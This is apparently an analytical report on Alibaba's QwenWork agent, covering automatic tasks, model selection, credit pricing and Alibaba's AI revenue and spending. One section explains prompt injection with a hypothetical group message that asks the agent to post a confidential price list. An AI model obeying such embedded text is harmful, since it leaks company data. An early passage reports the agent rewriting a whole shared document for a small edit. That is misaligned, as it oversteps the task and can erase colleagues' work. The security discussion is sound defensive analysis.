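DoNews' testers had more trouble when they gave Xiao Q a smaller job, turning one paragraph about staff duties into a list. It added a stray hyphen, then ran several lines together, then failed to get the list markers recognised, and finally rewrote the whole document. The result looked right, but when several people are editing a document, rewriting all of it could erase a colleague's changes. Alibaba's employees had complained about a similar fault in Wukong.

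### Five staff and more than 60 shop groups

Alibaba's main customer example is the department store chain Intime (银泰百货), which sells coupons for its shops during live broadcasts. According to the company's announcement, five staff used to go through more than 60 shop groups one by one, collect the details of each coupon, check them and copy them into a table. Now the groups and the table are linked to one workspace. The shops still post in their groups, and the agent gathers the information and updates the table.

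徐 and 周 add that over 200 people at at least 62 shops take part, and that each coupon needs checks on about 50 items before it goes on sale. DoNews' *办公AI的分水岭，Team Agent正在打通团队协作链路*, a commentary that strongly favours QwenWork, says the agent also checks regularly for missing material and reminds the person responsible.

The job suits an agent well because it consists mostly of finding and copying existing written information. Alibaba says the workload fell significantly, but doesn't give the hours saved or the error rate. The error rate matters because one coupon from each of 62 shops means about 3,100 items. An agent that gets 99% of them right still makes about 31 mistakes, and one of those could be a wrong price that customers then pay. The five staff would still have to check at least the prices and dates.

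The same commentary gives a more exact figure from the steelmaker Shagang (沙钢), where inspectors report on 229 transformers in 13 workshops through group chats. Turning those messages into a register used to take seven days and now takes about an hour. Both figures may be elapsed time, though, and a clerk probably didn't spend seven full days working on the register.

### When other people's messages start the agent

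Someone who asks for a report will look at it, but the results of an automatic task may go unchecked for days. Suppose 20 shortage messages arrive each day and the agent handles 95% of them correctly, a rate borrowed from Alibaba's figure for the Standard mode. The agent would then make one wrong entry a day on average, and the next step in the business may rely on that entry before anyone checks it.

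Many of these errors would be ordinary misunderstandings. If two assistants report the same shortage, the agent might file two transfers. If an assistant writes that a product had run out but that a box has turned up, the agent might order more anyway. The agent's own reply could also restart the task if it mentions the manager, unless QwenWork ignores the agent's messages.

Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. The agent's model receives the manager's rule and the assistant's message as text in the same context, and it can treat part of the message as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Someone in the group could report a shortage and add a request to post the full price list in the chat. If the agent can read the price list and write to the chat, the only protection left may be that the model refuses. Anyone who can post in a linked group can attempt this,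 which at Intime means more than 200 people.

How much damage such a message could do depends mainly on what the agent can access. Caoliao, an outside data service, recommends using the organisation's super administrator account to connect its data to QwenWork. This makes the connection unlikely to fail for lack of access, but an agent that answers shortage messages needs only an account that can read one inventory table and add rows to another.

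### Permissions, approvals, logs and rollback

Descriptions of QwenWork mention several safeguards. The agent has its own identity, so colleagues can see when it has written a message. Companies can grant and withdraw its permissions, and its actions leave a record, according to the DoNews commentary. QwenWork keeps the data of personal and company accounts apart, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Shared workspaces record changes and can restore earlier versions of files, according to 徐 and 周.

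Restoring an earlier version would repair the document Xiao Q rewrote, but it would not recall a message customers had already read or bring back goods a warehouse had already sent.

The separate identity also has limits. DoNews' testers had to connect DingTalk and then authorise the workspace to use a DingTalk account before Xiao Q could create an online document. If that account belongs to a senior manager, the company needs to know whether a junior colleague in the same workspace can get Xiao Q to open files that only the manager may see. The commentary lists permissions across systems and separation by role among the problems that still need work.

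Two other products have clear rules for unattended work. DingTalk's *Automation FAQ* says that automations in its AI Tables stop when the person who enabled them loses the necessary permissions. Snowflake, a data company, runs each automation with only its owner's current rights and keeps past runs visible for two months. Alibaba's announcement of QwenWork 2.0 doesn't explain what happens to an automatic task when its owner changes jobs or leaves. An administrator would need to know this before letting staff create dozens of these tasks.

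Approvals are harder to arrange when the user is absent. In August the desktop program asked for confirmation before deleting a file, which only works if someone is there to answer. According to the commentary, automatic tasks return decisions to people. Xiao Q did something like this at the seminar when it left the late drinks for people to confirm. In the shortage example, a manager could likewise have the agent prepare each transfer and wait for a person to approve it, at least above a certain value.

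OpenAI advises users to test a request in an ordinary chat before scheduling it and to check the first few runs, which is sensible for QwenWork too. DoNews' testers also instructed their ten-minute job to report when it could not fetch information. This was a useful precaution because Xiao Q had run into interface errors twice in their trial, and without that instruction a failed check might have looked like one that found nothing to report.

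### Which model runs the task, and what it costs

In its announcement, Alibaba did not name the model that runs automatic tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash is a reasonable guess, since Standard was the default setting in September and a cheap model suits a job that runs many times a day. But the tests of automatic tasks may have used a different model.

The announcement doesn't give a price in credits either, and the two predecessors charged for scheduled tasks in different ways. A scheduled run in QoderWork used credits just as a manual one did, while MuleRun charged for the time a task ran on its remote machine. This matters for a task that spends ten minutes waiting for a slow website, because waiting uses running time but no tokens.

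The 198-yuan company plan that 钛媒体's testers bought included 2,000 credits a month per seat. The higher plan cost 298 yuan per seat with a minimum of 50 seats, or at least 14,900 yuan a month. According to 钛媒体, the cheaper plan may not be worthwhile for a small team that only occasionally needs its messages summarised, but could pay off for a large company with many projects to follow.

Frequent checks could use up the allowance quickly. A job that runs every ten minutes of an eight-hour day runs 48 times a day, or 1,056 times in a month of 22 working days. At an assumed one credit per run, the job would use more than half of one seat's credits, and at two credits per run it would exceed them. A task that runs only when a shortage message arrives, at 20 messages a day, would run 440 times in the same month.

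## Ten models to choose from, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba began letting QwenWork users pick models by name. It added ten models, including its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and models from five other Chinese developers. Less than three months earlier, it had planned to limit the choice to Standard and Advanced, according to Zhitong Finance's *Qianwen Office launched Qwen3.8-Flash for the first time* (2026). 第一财经's *千问办公上线Qwen4-Max、MiniMax等10款模型* (2026) reported that people on individual plans and the enterprise standard plan could now choose freely.

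QwenWork had offered outside models before. On 14 August, Alibaba added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to a "frontier models" tier, as 郑 reported in *千问办公引入智谱、DeepSeek，打响模型聚合大战*. They seem to have disappeared from the menu during the autumn. At the end of October, 郑 found no clear way to select an outside model, and in November 智东西 wrote that QwenWork had "finally" moved beyond Alibaba's own models.

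By then Alibaba was behind its competitors. Tencent's WorkBuddy already had models from several developers, and on 29 October ByteDance opened Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models to business customers of its Doubao office agent. Alibaba followed 18 days later, so competition was probably one reason. According to 杨, Alibaba said it did so because people were using the agent for more kinds of work and models differ clearly in quality, speed and cost.

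智东西 names nine models, with QwenWork's advice on using six of them:

| Model | Developer | Suggested work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Complex reasoning |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Sorting out rules, checking plans, simulations, 3D displays |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Same as GLM-5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Alibaba | Frequent tasks: drafting text, extracting information, organising material |
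| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | Same as Qwen3.8-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Same as Qwen3.8-Flash |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | – |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniMax | – |
| Step-5-Preview | StepFun | – |

The tenth may be Qwen3.8-Max, although that was already in the menu. None of the nine comes from Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu, which all have office agents of their own.

The advice helps someone decide between a cheap model and a strong one, but a person who wants to tidy up meeting notes still has three Flash models to choose from and no reason to prefer one over another.

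### Standard, Advanced and the price of each model

The Standard and Advanced modes are probably still available. 杨 writes that Alibaba added the new models to the three existing choices, which were these two modes and Qwen3.8-Max. Standard was the default in September, and Alibaba announced no change in November, so someone who never opens the menu is probably still using Standard.

The Qwen3.8-Flash on the new list may be the same entry as Standard, which the menu labelled with that model's name in September. If they are separate, users can choose between the version of Flash that Alibaba tuned for office work and the ordinary one, though few will know that the two differ.

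Alibaba published no credit rates for the individual models. This is a serious gap, since lower cost was one of its reasons for letting users choose a model. Qoder, Alibaba's coding agent, shows each model's credit multiplier before the user sends a request.

Developers' prices give a rough idea of the difference between Alibaba's own models. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million tokens of new input and $4.50 per million tokens of output, according to 一水. Cached input costs as little as 0.5 yuan, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. The table applies these prices to the earlier example of an agent job with 200,000 tokens of new input, 800,000 of cached input and 50,000 of output:

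| | Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| New input, yuan per million tokens | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Cached input, yuan per million tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output, yuan per million tokens | 2.7 | 30.3 |
| Whole job, yuan | 0.375 | 3.94 |

The flagship costs about ten times as much if both models use the same number of tokens. QwenWork's credits may follow a different ratio.

Prices can also change after a user has chosen a model. On Alibaba's Token Plan, a separate subscription for developers, the preview of Qwen4-Max cost as little as a tenth of the normal price. When the preview ended, Alibaba redirected the preview's users to the finished model at full price, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview*.

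### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened the preview on 11 November and released the finished model on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), which cites Alibaba's announcement. QwenWork offered the preview from the first day.

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion of them per token, a quarter fewer than its predecessor. It accepts images and has a context window of a million tokens. It has the same main parts as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to 杨, so techniques that made the small model cheap also lower the cost of the large one.

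On Alibaba's own Work360 test, the average cost per task fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max. Part of the saving came from using fewer tokens. For the same performance, Qwen4-Max needed 24% fewer at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 35% fewer at "high". The average price per token must also have fallen by roughly 35% to 45%, so at least half of the saving came from Alibaba's lower prices.

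In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Qwen4-Max scored nine points higher than Qwen3.8-Max on the Intelligence Index and cost about 67% less to run on the same set of tests, 一水 reports.

In an article carried by 钛媒体, testers from AIX财经 said that when they asked QwenWork to design bags, magnets and stickers for a conference, the newer preview model's designs looked worse than those from Qwen3.8-Max. The preview also missed the rival's deal with a singer in their marketing test.

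Qwen4-Max also came with Live Delivery, a feature in which the agent hands over a usable first version and then improves it while the user comments. In Alibaba's example, a physics website for schools went through 14 usable versions. On a long report, this could save a lot of waiting because the user could correct a wrong direction early. But each round uses tokens, so someone who keeps asking for improvements could use more tokens than a single finished version would need.

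### What a cheaper flagship means for the cheap mode

Standard is worth using if it saves more money than its extra mistakes cost. If the 58% saving on Work360 also applied to the job in the table, that job would have cost about 9.40 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max, and choosing Flash would have saved 9 yuan. Flash saves about 3.60 yuan compared with Qwen4-Max.

At a wage of 60 yuan an hour, 3.60 yuan pays for less than four minutes of work, so Flash is now the cheaper choice only if its result needs less than that much extra correction compared with the flagship's. The limit used to be nine minutes. The lower limit is a good reason to start with the flagship for a single report that somebody will read carefully.

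Flash's speed advantage may also have shrunk. On 30 November Alibaba raised Qwen4-Max's output speed for developers to more than 100 tokens a second without changing the price, according to 凤凰网科技's *千问Qwen4-Max API提速至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026). Artificial Analysis had measured 54 tokens a second for Flash-Next. It is no longer clear that Qwen4-Max is the slower model, though the two figures come from different services and QwenWork's users may get neither speed.

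The case for a cheap mode is much stronger when a job runs often. An automatic task that runs every ten minutes of the working day runs 1,056 times a month. If each run is a tenth the size of the job in the table, the task would cost about 40 yuan a month with Flash and 416 yuan with Qwen4-Max. Usually nothing has happened when the task runs, so a stronger model would add little.

Alibaba still has its own reason to keep routine work on Flash, which needs much less computing power. Qwen4-Max uses about 12 times as many parameters per token as Flash-Next, down from about 16 times for Qwen3.8-Max, and the computing power needed is roughly proportional. Alibaba also plans to release smaller Qwen4 models. If one of them replaces Flash in Standard, the price gap could widen again, or the quality gap could narrow.

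### Fixed modes, free choice and routing

A short menu suits people who want the work done and have no interest in models, because they can't make a bad choice between GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro if neither is listed. It also makes the product easier to build. As 郑 points out, models differ in how they call tools, format their output and handle long contexts, so the harness has to work with every model on the menu. Alibaba built a custom harness for the office version of Flash, and nobody outside the company knows how well it works with Kimi or Step.

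Skills make this harder. A company with 20 shared skills has 40 combinations to test with two models and 200 with ten. Most companies will test each skill with only one model, and an employee who runs it with another may get a different result.

The strongest argument for offering many models is that no model is best at every job. The conference designs and the marketing plan are small examples, since both users were better off being able to go back to Qwen3.8-Max. A company that finds GLM more reliable for work on its contracts can use it without leaving QwenWork. Alibaba can also offer another company's model where Qwen is weak instead of waiting for Qwen to improve, although it then loses some feedback that could have improved Qwen.

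Most of these benefits go to people who compare results. Everyone else can rely on a sensible default, so a long menu does little harm if Standard stays at the top. The missing credit rates are a larger problem, because users need them to match cost to a task.

A third possibility is routing, where the user only describes the task, and software estimates its difficulty and picks a model. The software could also switch models partway through a job, as Alibaba Cloud advised QoderWork users to do by hand. As 郑 wrote in August, suppliers haven't settled when to switch, or whether to route each request separately or a whole task at once.

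Alibaba Cloud says the conversation carries over when a user changes models in the middle of a QoderWork task. But the stored calculations behind the cached-token discount work only for the model that made them, so the new model has to process the whole history itself. With 100,000 tokens of history, the first call to Qwen4-Max would cost about 1 yuan for input instead of 0.05 yuan. For a short step in a long job, switching may cost more than it saves.

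Routing whole tasks avoids this, and the router doesn't have to be perfect. Imagine 1,000 jobs the size of the one in the table, of which 50 are too hard for Flash:

| Who does the work | Hard jobs that go to Flash | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flash does everything | 50 | 375 yuan |
| Qwen4-Max does everything | 0 | 3,940 yuan |
| The user always picks the right model | 0 | about 550 yuan |
| A router picks correctly nine times in ten | 5 | about 870 yuan |

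The router costs more than having an expert user choose the model, mainly because it sends 95 easy jobs to the flagship. It still costs less than a quarter as much as using the flagship for everything, and it sends 45 of the 50 hard jobs to the flagship. Real hard jobs are usually longer, which would raise the cost in every other row more sharply than in the first.

Users have to trust a router, though. A supplier that sells fixed-price subscriptions saves money whenever its router picks a cheaper model, and users see only the result. They could find mistakes more easily if the supplier showed which model did the work and let them repeat the job with a stronger one.

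Alibaba already offers automatic routing in other products, including Qoder and the Token Plan, whose "auto" model matches each request to an underlying model and balances quality against cost. It has announced nothing similar for QwenWork. In August QwenWork's users mostly chose for themselves, and in November 智东西 described getting the agent to pick the right model as an unsolved problem. Advanced mode could be doing some routing without showing users, since Alibaba never named the model behind it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

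### What administrators can control

Company administrators can choose which models each department, user group or person may use, according to 杨. ByteDance introduced similar controls when it opened its Doubao office agent to outside models.

An administrator could give customer service only Qwen3.8-Flash and give the finance team both Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen4-Max. Finance staff would have a cheap model and a strong one, much like the two modes Alibaba had planned in August, except that their own company would have chosen both models. This control may be the most useful part of the November update for a large organisation, because one person can test the models so that hundreds of colleagues don't have to choose.

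However, a person's department is only a rough guide to how difficult their tasks are. Lawyers also rename files, and someone in customer service may occasionally have to analyse a year of complaints. If the rules are strict, that person needs a quick way to request a stronger model. Otherwise, they will probably paste the complaints into another chatbot.

Administrators may also want to restrict outside models to protect confidential data. Alibaba didn't say in its announcement whether requests to Kimi or GLM stay on its own servers or go to the models' developers. A company that handles clients' contracts should find out before it makes all ten models available.

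## QwenWork in Alibaba's plan to earn money from AI

Alibaba earns money from AI in three ways. It rents out computing power, for example to a carmaker that needs chips to train a driving system. It charges by the token for the use of models, a business called model-as-a-service (MaaS). And it sells subscriptions to applications, including QwenWork.

A developer who sends twice as many tokens pays about twice as much, so Alibaba's income rises with its costs. A QwenWork subscriber pays the same for one report a month as for 50, as long as the credits last, and the credits limit how much Alibaba spends on serving that subscriber. People on the free plan bring in no income, so Alibaba has to cover the cost of serving them with money from elsewhere.

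Renting out computing power probably brings in most of Alibaba's money from AI. AI-related products in its cloud business earned 12.4 billion yuan from April to June 2026, or 49.5 billion a year at that rate. In August, Alibaba put its model and application services at a little over 16 billion yuan a year. Even if the cloud figure includes all of those services, about two-thirds of the total came from other sources.

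### The 30 billion yuan target

Alibaba measures this business by annualised recurring revenue (ARR), which is current recurring revenue expressed as a yearly rate. In May 2026, chief executive Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) forecast that the ARR of model and application services would pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year, as Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported. The forecast covered Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for selling access to models.

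On 20 August, Wu told investors that the figure had passed 16 billion, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Management kept the year-end target. The August figure is still the latest available because coverage of the November results focused on other measures.

ARR would have to grow about 15% a month to rise from 16 billion to 30 billion by the end of December. Revenue from AI-related cloud products rose 45% between the June and September quarters, or about 13% a month. At that pace, ARR would reach about 27 to 28 billion by the end of the year, so the target is ambitious but achievable.

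ARR can also make income look steadier than it is. If a company spends 1 million yuan on tokens in August for a single project, annualising that month gives 12 million yuan, even if the company spends nothing in September. Yearly subscriptions are a much safer basis for ARR than tokens bought as needed.

It is also unclear whether QwenWork subscriptions count towards the target. In his prepared remarks, Wu gave the 16 billion as the ARR of "model and application services, including MaaS", but later in the call management used it for MaaS alone. Directly after introducing QwenWork, Wu said he expected "productivity agents to become another engine of ARR growth", which suggests that the broader definition applies.

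QwenWork would need many subscribers to make a difference to either figure. An individual standard subscription at 78 yuan a month brings in 936 yuan a year, so 1 billion yuan of ARR takes almost 1.1 million subscribers, or about 420,000 seats at the enterprise standard price of 198 yuan. QwenWork would have needed 15 million new individual subscribers in little more than four months to close the whole gap between August and the year-end target. Token sales therefore have to supply most of the ARR growth in 2026, and QwenWork matters more for growth after that.

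### Selling results instead of tokens

In the August call, an analyst from JPMorgan asked which part of the AI business would end up making the money. Alibaba replied, in part, that selling large language models through APIs, the interfaces that developers' programs use to call a model, was "a short-term transitional approach" and certainly not the final business model.

Statementdog's transcript attributes the remark only to an unidentified company representative. The speaker may well have been Wu, because the analyst was following up on his comments. Speaking through an interpreter, the representative called the remark a personal opinion and said that people inside Alibaba disagreed.

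The speaker expected most of the value in the near term to be in chips and cloud infrastructure, and did not propose giving up token sales soon. Alibaba would switch to selling finished products and results, including research and development work, when AI reached or approached artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. These would sell at much higher prices than tokens do today.

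QwenWork is a step in that direction, because its users can ask for a slide deck without thinking about tokens. But Alibaba still charges for the work done, including failed attempts such as those in August's rocket simulation.

If Alibaba charged for results, it would pay for each failed attempt in Standard and for the second try in a stronger mode. It would then have a direct financial reason to find out which jobs Flash can do.

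### Two segments, one profitable

Alibaba reorganised its accounts in the June quarter, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). It put its model laboratories, the consumer Qwen business and QwenWork into a segment called AI Labs and Applications, and put the cloud business and T-Head, its chip designer, into another called AI Cloud and Compute Services.

The table shows both segments in billions of yuan. Adjusted EBITA is Alibaba's measure of operating profit before interest, tax, amortisation and certain other items. The September-quarter figures are from the company's results, as reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

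| | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI Labs and Applications: revenue | 3.34 | 4.44 |
| AI Labs and Applications: adjusted EBITA | −13.86 | −10.50 |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services: revenue | 48.44 | 60.97 |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services: adjusted EBITA | 5.63 | 8.84 |
| Both segments together: adjusted EBITA | −8.23 | −1.67 |

Together, the two segments were not far from breaking even by September. The cloud business's profit margin rose from 11.6% to 14.5%. AI Labs and Applications lost 2.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue, down from 4.2.

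Alibaba doesn't publish separate revenue or profit for QwenWork, and readers can infer little about either from the segment totals. The June quarter ended more than a month before QwenWork opened, so any agent income in that quarter came from the older agents. QwenWork was open for about two months of the September quarter, partly with free credits, and the Qwen app also began selling subscriptions in August.

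The segment's revenue rose 51% from a year earlier, which Alibaba attributed mainly to demand for agent products. It exceeded the 3.52 billion yuan that analysts had expected, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). QwenWork probably contributed, but other products in the segment may have too. Even if QwenWork had brought in the entire increase of 1.1 billion yuan since the June quarter, that would have covered about a tenth of the segment's loss.

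The smaller loss isn't clear evidence that QwenWork costs Alibaba less, either. In August, finance chief Toby Xu (Xu Hong) expected the loss to shrink because of more efficient model training and lower marketing spending on the Qwen app. The September loss had tripled from 3.44 billion yuan a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the increase to its investment in AI and the growing cost of running inference for the Qwen app, without mentioning QwenWork.

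Model training costs the same whether QwenWork has a thousand users or 50 million. Alibaba would train Qwen models even without QwenWork, because developers buy them and the Qwen app depends on them. A fair account of QwenWork's costs would include inference, support, marketing and its own development, plus some share of training. QwenWork could look profitable or deeply unprofitable depending on the size of that share.

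### How the same use can raise cloud sales and costs

Suppose a company buys 100 QwenWork seats for 19,800 yuan a month. The company's requests use chips in Alibaba's data centres. If the AI Labs and Applications segment pays the cloud segment for this computing, the cloud segment gains revenue and AI Labs and Applications takes on an equal expense. The group's income is still 19,800 yuan, from which it has to pay for the electricity, chips and staff.

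Alibaba's cloud segment sells a lot to the company's other segments. In the June quarter, AI-related products made up 35% of the cloud segment's revenue from outside customers, which implies outside revenue of about 35 billion yuan. The other 13 billion or so, more than a quarter of the segment's total, must have come from within Alibaba. The accounts don't show how much of that was for QwenWork.

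For this reason, the cloud business's revenue from outside customers is a better guide than its total revenue. It grew 64% from a year earlier in the September quarter, while total cloud revenue grew 53%. The acceleration evidently came from outside demand, not simply from Alibaba charging itself for more computing.

QwenWork can add to outside revenue when a customer buys something beyond the subscription. The company with 100 seats may move its files to Alibaba Cloud so that automatic tasks can reach them, or rent a larger database for a booking site that an employee built. Wu argued in August that agents increase demand for ordinary processors, storage, databases and networks as well as for AI chips. This is plausible because an agent that opens files and runs scripts needs all of them. However, no published figure connects this increase to QwenWork.

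Alibaba may not lose much when QwenWork's users choose another developer's model, an option they have had since November. Management said in August that Alibaba earned similar gross margins on its own models and outside models on its platform. If the same is true in QwenWork, the number of jobs and the size of the chosen model matter more to Alibaba's profit than who developed the model.

Alibaba can also earn money from customers of a competing agent. Qwen3.8-Flash runs only on Alibaba's servers, so when testers used it inside Tencent's WorkBuddy in the autumn, Alibaba presumably received the token fees. It earned less than it would have from a QwenWork subscriber, but it did not have to provide the rest of the product.

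### Data centres, cash and the November warning

Alibaba has to build computing capacity before it can sell it. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. The drop was mainly because equipment arrives unevenly, and September-quarter spending was still 60% higher than a year before. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. By the end of September 2026 it had spent roughly 240 billion of that.

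The spending exceeds the cash from Alibaba's operations, which was 15.7 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 第一财经. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative 34.5 billion yuan, compared with negative 44.7 billion in the June quarter. The e-commerce business earned 38.9 billion yuan of adjusted EBITA, which was more than three times the loss of AI Labs and Applications but not enough to cover the data centres as well. Alibaba also raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars from new shares in August and intends to spend all of it on AI.

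Customers prepaid more for cloud services in the September quarter, which reduced Alibaba's cash outflow. Alibaba now owes them the computing power they paid for, and it can't use the same chips to run QwenWork jobs for free.

Management gave investors a simple rule for when the investment would pay for itself. AI equipment now earns back its cost in about three years and lasts about five. Let K be the value of the equipment Alibaba owns and g the rate at which it adds more. The equipment returns K/3 a year, and new equipment costs gK, so:

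cash flow = K/3 − gK

This is positive when g is below 33%. If better margins and cheaper in-house chips shorten the payback period to two and a half years, the limit rises to 40%. The rule leaves out the costs of developing models and replacing old equipment, so the real limit is lower. Management said in August that it had chosen to grow faster than the rule allows because AI was still at an early stage.

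The plan became less certain in November, when Wu told investors that governments around the world were changing their policies on computing power and that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for capacity and total investment. The targets include 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). New export controls also made supplies for the coming year uncertain. Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year, down from the 50% Alibaba had earlier indicated.

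Wu announced no immediate cut in spending, which he said would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028 as T-Head supplied more chips. Wu also kept the goal of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a margin of 20%. Xu said Alibaba would invest "prudently" and try to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*.

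Scarce computing power gives Alibaba a stronger reason to keep QwenWork's users on a small model. In August, management said that demand would continue to exceed supply and cited an industry view that the shortage would last until at least 2030. During the shortage, Alibaba cannot sell the chip time it uses for free office tasks to paying customers. A free task therefore costs Alibaba closer to what a developer would have paid for that time than to the price of the electricity.

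### Two Qwen subscriptions and 46.7 million users

The Qwen app's paid plans started at a lower price than QwenWork's. They cost 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month for what Alibaba (2026) called productivity and professional features, while QwenWork's individual plans cost 78 and 158 yuan a month at launch.

Someone who needs two presentations a month could reasonably try the cheapest Qwen plan first, at 19 yuan. QwenWork offers more to people who want an agent to work in their own folders, run on a schedule or act in DingTalk, but many individuals may not need that. Alibaba earns money either way, though one standard QwenWork subscriber brings in about as much as four people on the cheapest Qwen plan. Companies that want to manage their employees' access are a clearer market for QwenWork.

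QwenWork has many users to sell to. QuestMobile counted 46.7 million monthly users in October 2026. For all AI office products that month, it counted 110 million users on phones and 82 million on computers. QwenWork's share would be roughly a quarter to two-fifths of all users, depending on how many people use both kinds of device, if all the counts define a user in the same way.

DingTalk complicates the comparison because Alibaba has built QwenWork into it. A count could include everyone who opens the agent in DingTalk, or only people who open QwenWork's own app, desktop program or website. DingTalk's very large user base would raise the broader count, which could also treat someone who once tapped a button in a group chat the same as someone who uses the agent all day. Neither count measures how many people would pay.

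Nobody has published the number of paying QwenWork users. According to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), Alibaba reported in November only that industries had adopted QwenWork widely. For Accio, its AI workbench for businesses in cross-border trade, Alibaba reported 100,000 paying companies, twice as many as a quarter earlier. Companies tend to publish numbers that make them look good, so the number for QwenWork may still have been small. QwenWork had also been open for less than two months when the quarter ended, so a count at that stage would have shown little about renewals.

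Competition from Tencent's WorkBuddy and ByteDance's Doubao Work limits what Alibaba can charge for QwenWork. All three companies can reach customers through an established workplace or messaging service, and all three now offer models from outside developers, so a customer who likes Kimi or DeepSeek has no particular need for QwenWork. Tencent can also afford to compete for a long time. Its capital spending in the September quarter was 65.1 billion yuan, more than Alibaba's.

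The effort of setting up QwenWork is probably its best protection against losing customers. A company that has linked 60 shop groups, written 20 skills and decided who may see which files will hesitate to repeat that work in WorkBuddy to save a few yuan per seat. Someone who only uses QwenWork to tidy up notes has little to set up again and can leave in a minute.

### An edition for online merchants

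Merchants on Alibaba's shopping sites are obvious customers because they already pay the company for advertising and other services. In August, management said the e-commerce business would work with QwenWork on agents for merchants. QwenWork E-commerce followed in October. It connects to a merchant's data on the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and helps run the shop, according to 饶.

This solves a problem general office agents have. The agent that added up nine months of shop records in October had to work out what each row of an unfamiliar spreadsheet meant. In a merchant edition, Alibaba's own software produced the records, so Alibaba knows what an order, a refund or a product listing is and can write the definitions into the tools once, for all customers.

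Merchants can also judge the agent's value fairly directly by comparing sales or hours of work before and after they start using it, whereas an office manager may never find out what a better meeting summary was worth. If the agent increases sales, a merchant can easily justify a monthly fee.

Alibaba could earn considerable income by selling agents to merchants. Merchants provided most or all of its 82.5 billion yuan of customer management revenue in China in the June quarter, mainly for advertising and marketing services. If they spent another 1% of that amount on agents, Alibaba would earn about 0.8 billion yuan more a quarter, almost a fifth of the revenue of AI Labs and Applications in the September quarter. But customer management revenue fell 5% from a year earlier in the September quarter, or grew 1% after adjustment for a support programme, so merchants may have little money to spare.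 If they cut advertising to pay for agents, Alibaba would only be moving income from one segment to another.

Several merchants told 饶 that the AI tools they already have produced worse results than they had expected. Generated pictures could distort the product, much of the output needed more work before use, and some functions cost extra, so the merchants had little reason to continue. Distorted pictures are a serious problem for a shop because customers may return a product that looks different from its picture.

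Those complaints concerned earlier tools, and Accio's growth shows that some merchants will pay for an agent. Accio had more than 50,000 paying merchants by August and later reached 100,000. But its customers trade across borders, so an agent can help them with foreign languages, suppliers and customs rules. A small Taobao shop that sells socks within China needs less of this help, so Accio's numbers are only a rough guide to demand for the merchant edition.

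### Can a cheap mode build a paying business?

The argument for Standard is that Alibaba can afford to let many people try QwenWork and wait for some of them to subscribe. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the model.

Suppose a free user runs ten jobs a month and a subscriber on the 78-yuan plan runs 40. Each is the size of the agent job priced earlier, which costs 0.375 yuan with Qwen3.8-Flash or 3.94 yuan with Qwen4-Max at developers' prices. The calculation uses those prices because Alibaba could sell the computing power to developers instead:

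| Per month | Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a free user | 3.75 yuan | 39.40 yuan |
| Cost of a subscriber | 15 yuan | 157.60 yuan |
| Left from a 78-yuan subscription | 63 yuan | −79.60 yuan |
| Share of users who must subscribe to cover everyone's use | 5.6% | No share is enough |

With Flash, fees from about 2.6 million subscribers would cover the computing costs of all 46.7 million users. With Qwen4-Max, each subscriber would add to the loss, although in practice their credits would probably run out before they had run 40 jobs. If all 46.7 million people used the free plan, their jobs would cost about 0.5 billion yuan a quarter with Flash, or 5% of what AI Labs and Applications lost in the September quarter. With Qwen4-Max, they would cost 5.5 billion yuan, more than half of that loss.

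So Alibaba could hardly offer QwenWork free to tens of millions of people without a small model. However, the calculation covers only computing costs, not staff, marketing or model training, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how many jobs a typical user runs.

The number of jobs is also the main weakness in the argument, because people use more of something when it becomes faster and cheaper. If free users ran 40 jobs a month instead of ten, the share who must subscribe would rise from 5.6% to 19%. Standard's reported 75% saving in tokens would disappear if people gave it four times as much work. Automatic tasks make such an increase easy, because nobody has to wait for a job that checks for messages every ten minutes.

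A good free mode can also give people less reason to subscribe. If Standard really handles 95% of daily tasks and uses fewer credits, someone with light office work may never need more than the free allowance. A subscriber's 2,000 credits also last longer, so fewer people will buy extra credits or move up to the 158-yuan plan. In both cases, Alibaba saves computing power but gives up some revenue.

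Free users can still be valuable to Alibaba if they bring QwenWork into their workplaces. An employee who has used it for months is more likely to ask for a company account, which shared workspaces require. Companies also have more reason than individuals to pay for controls over models and data.

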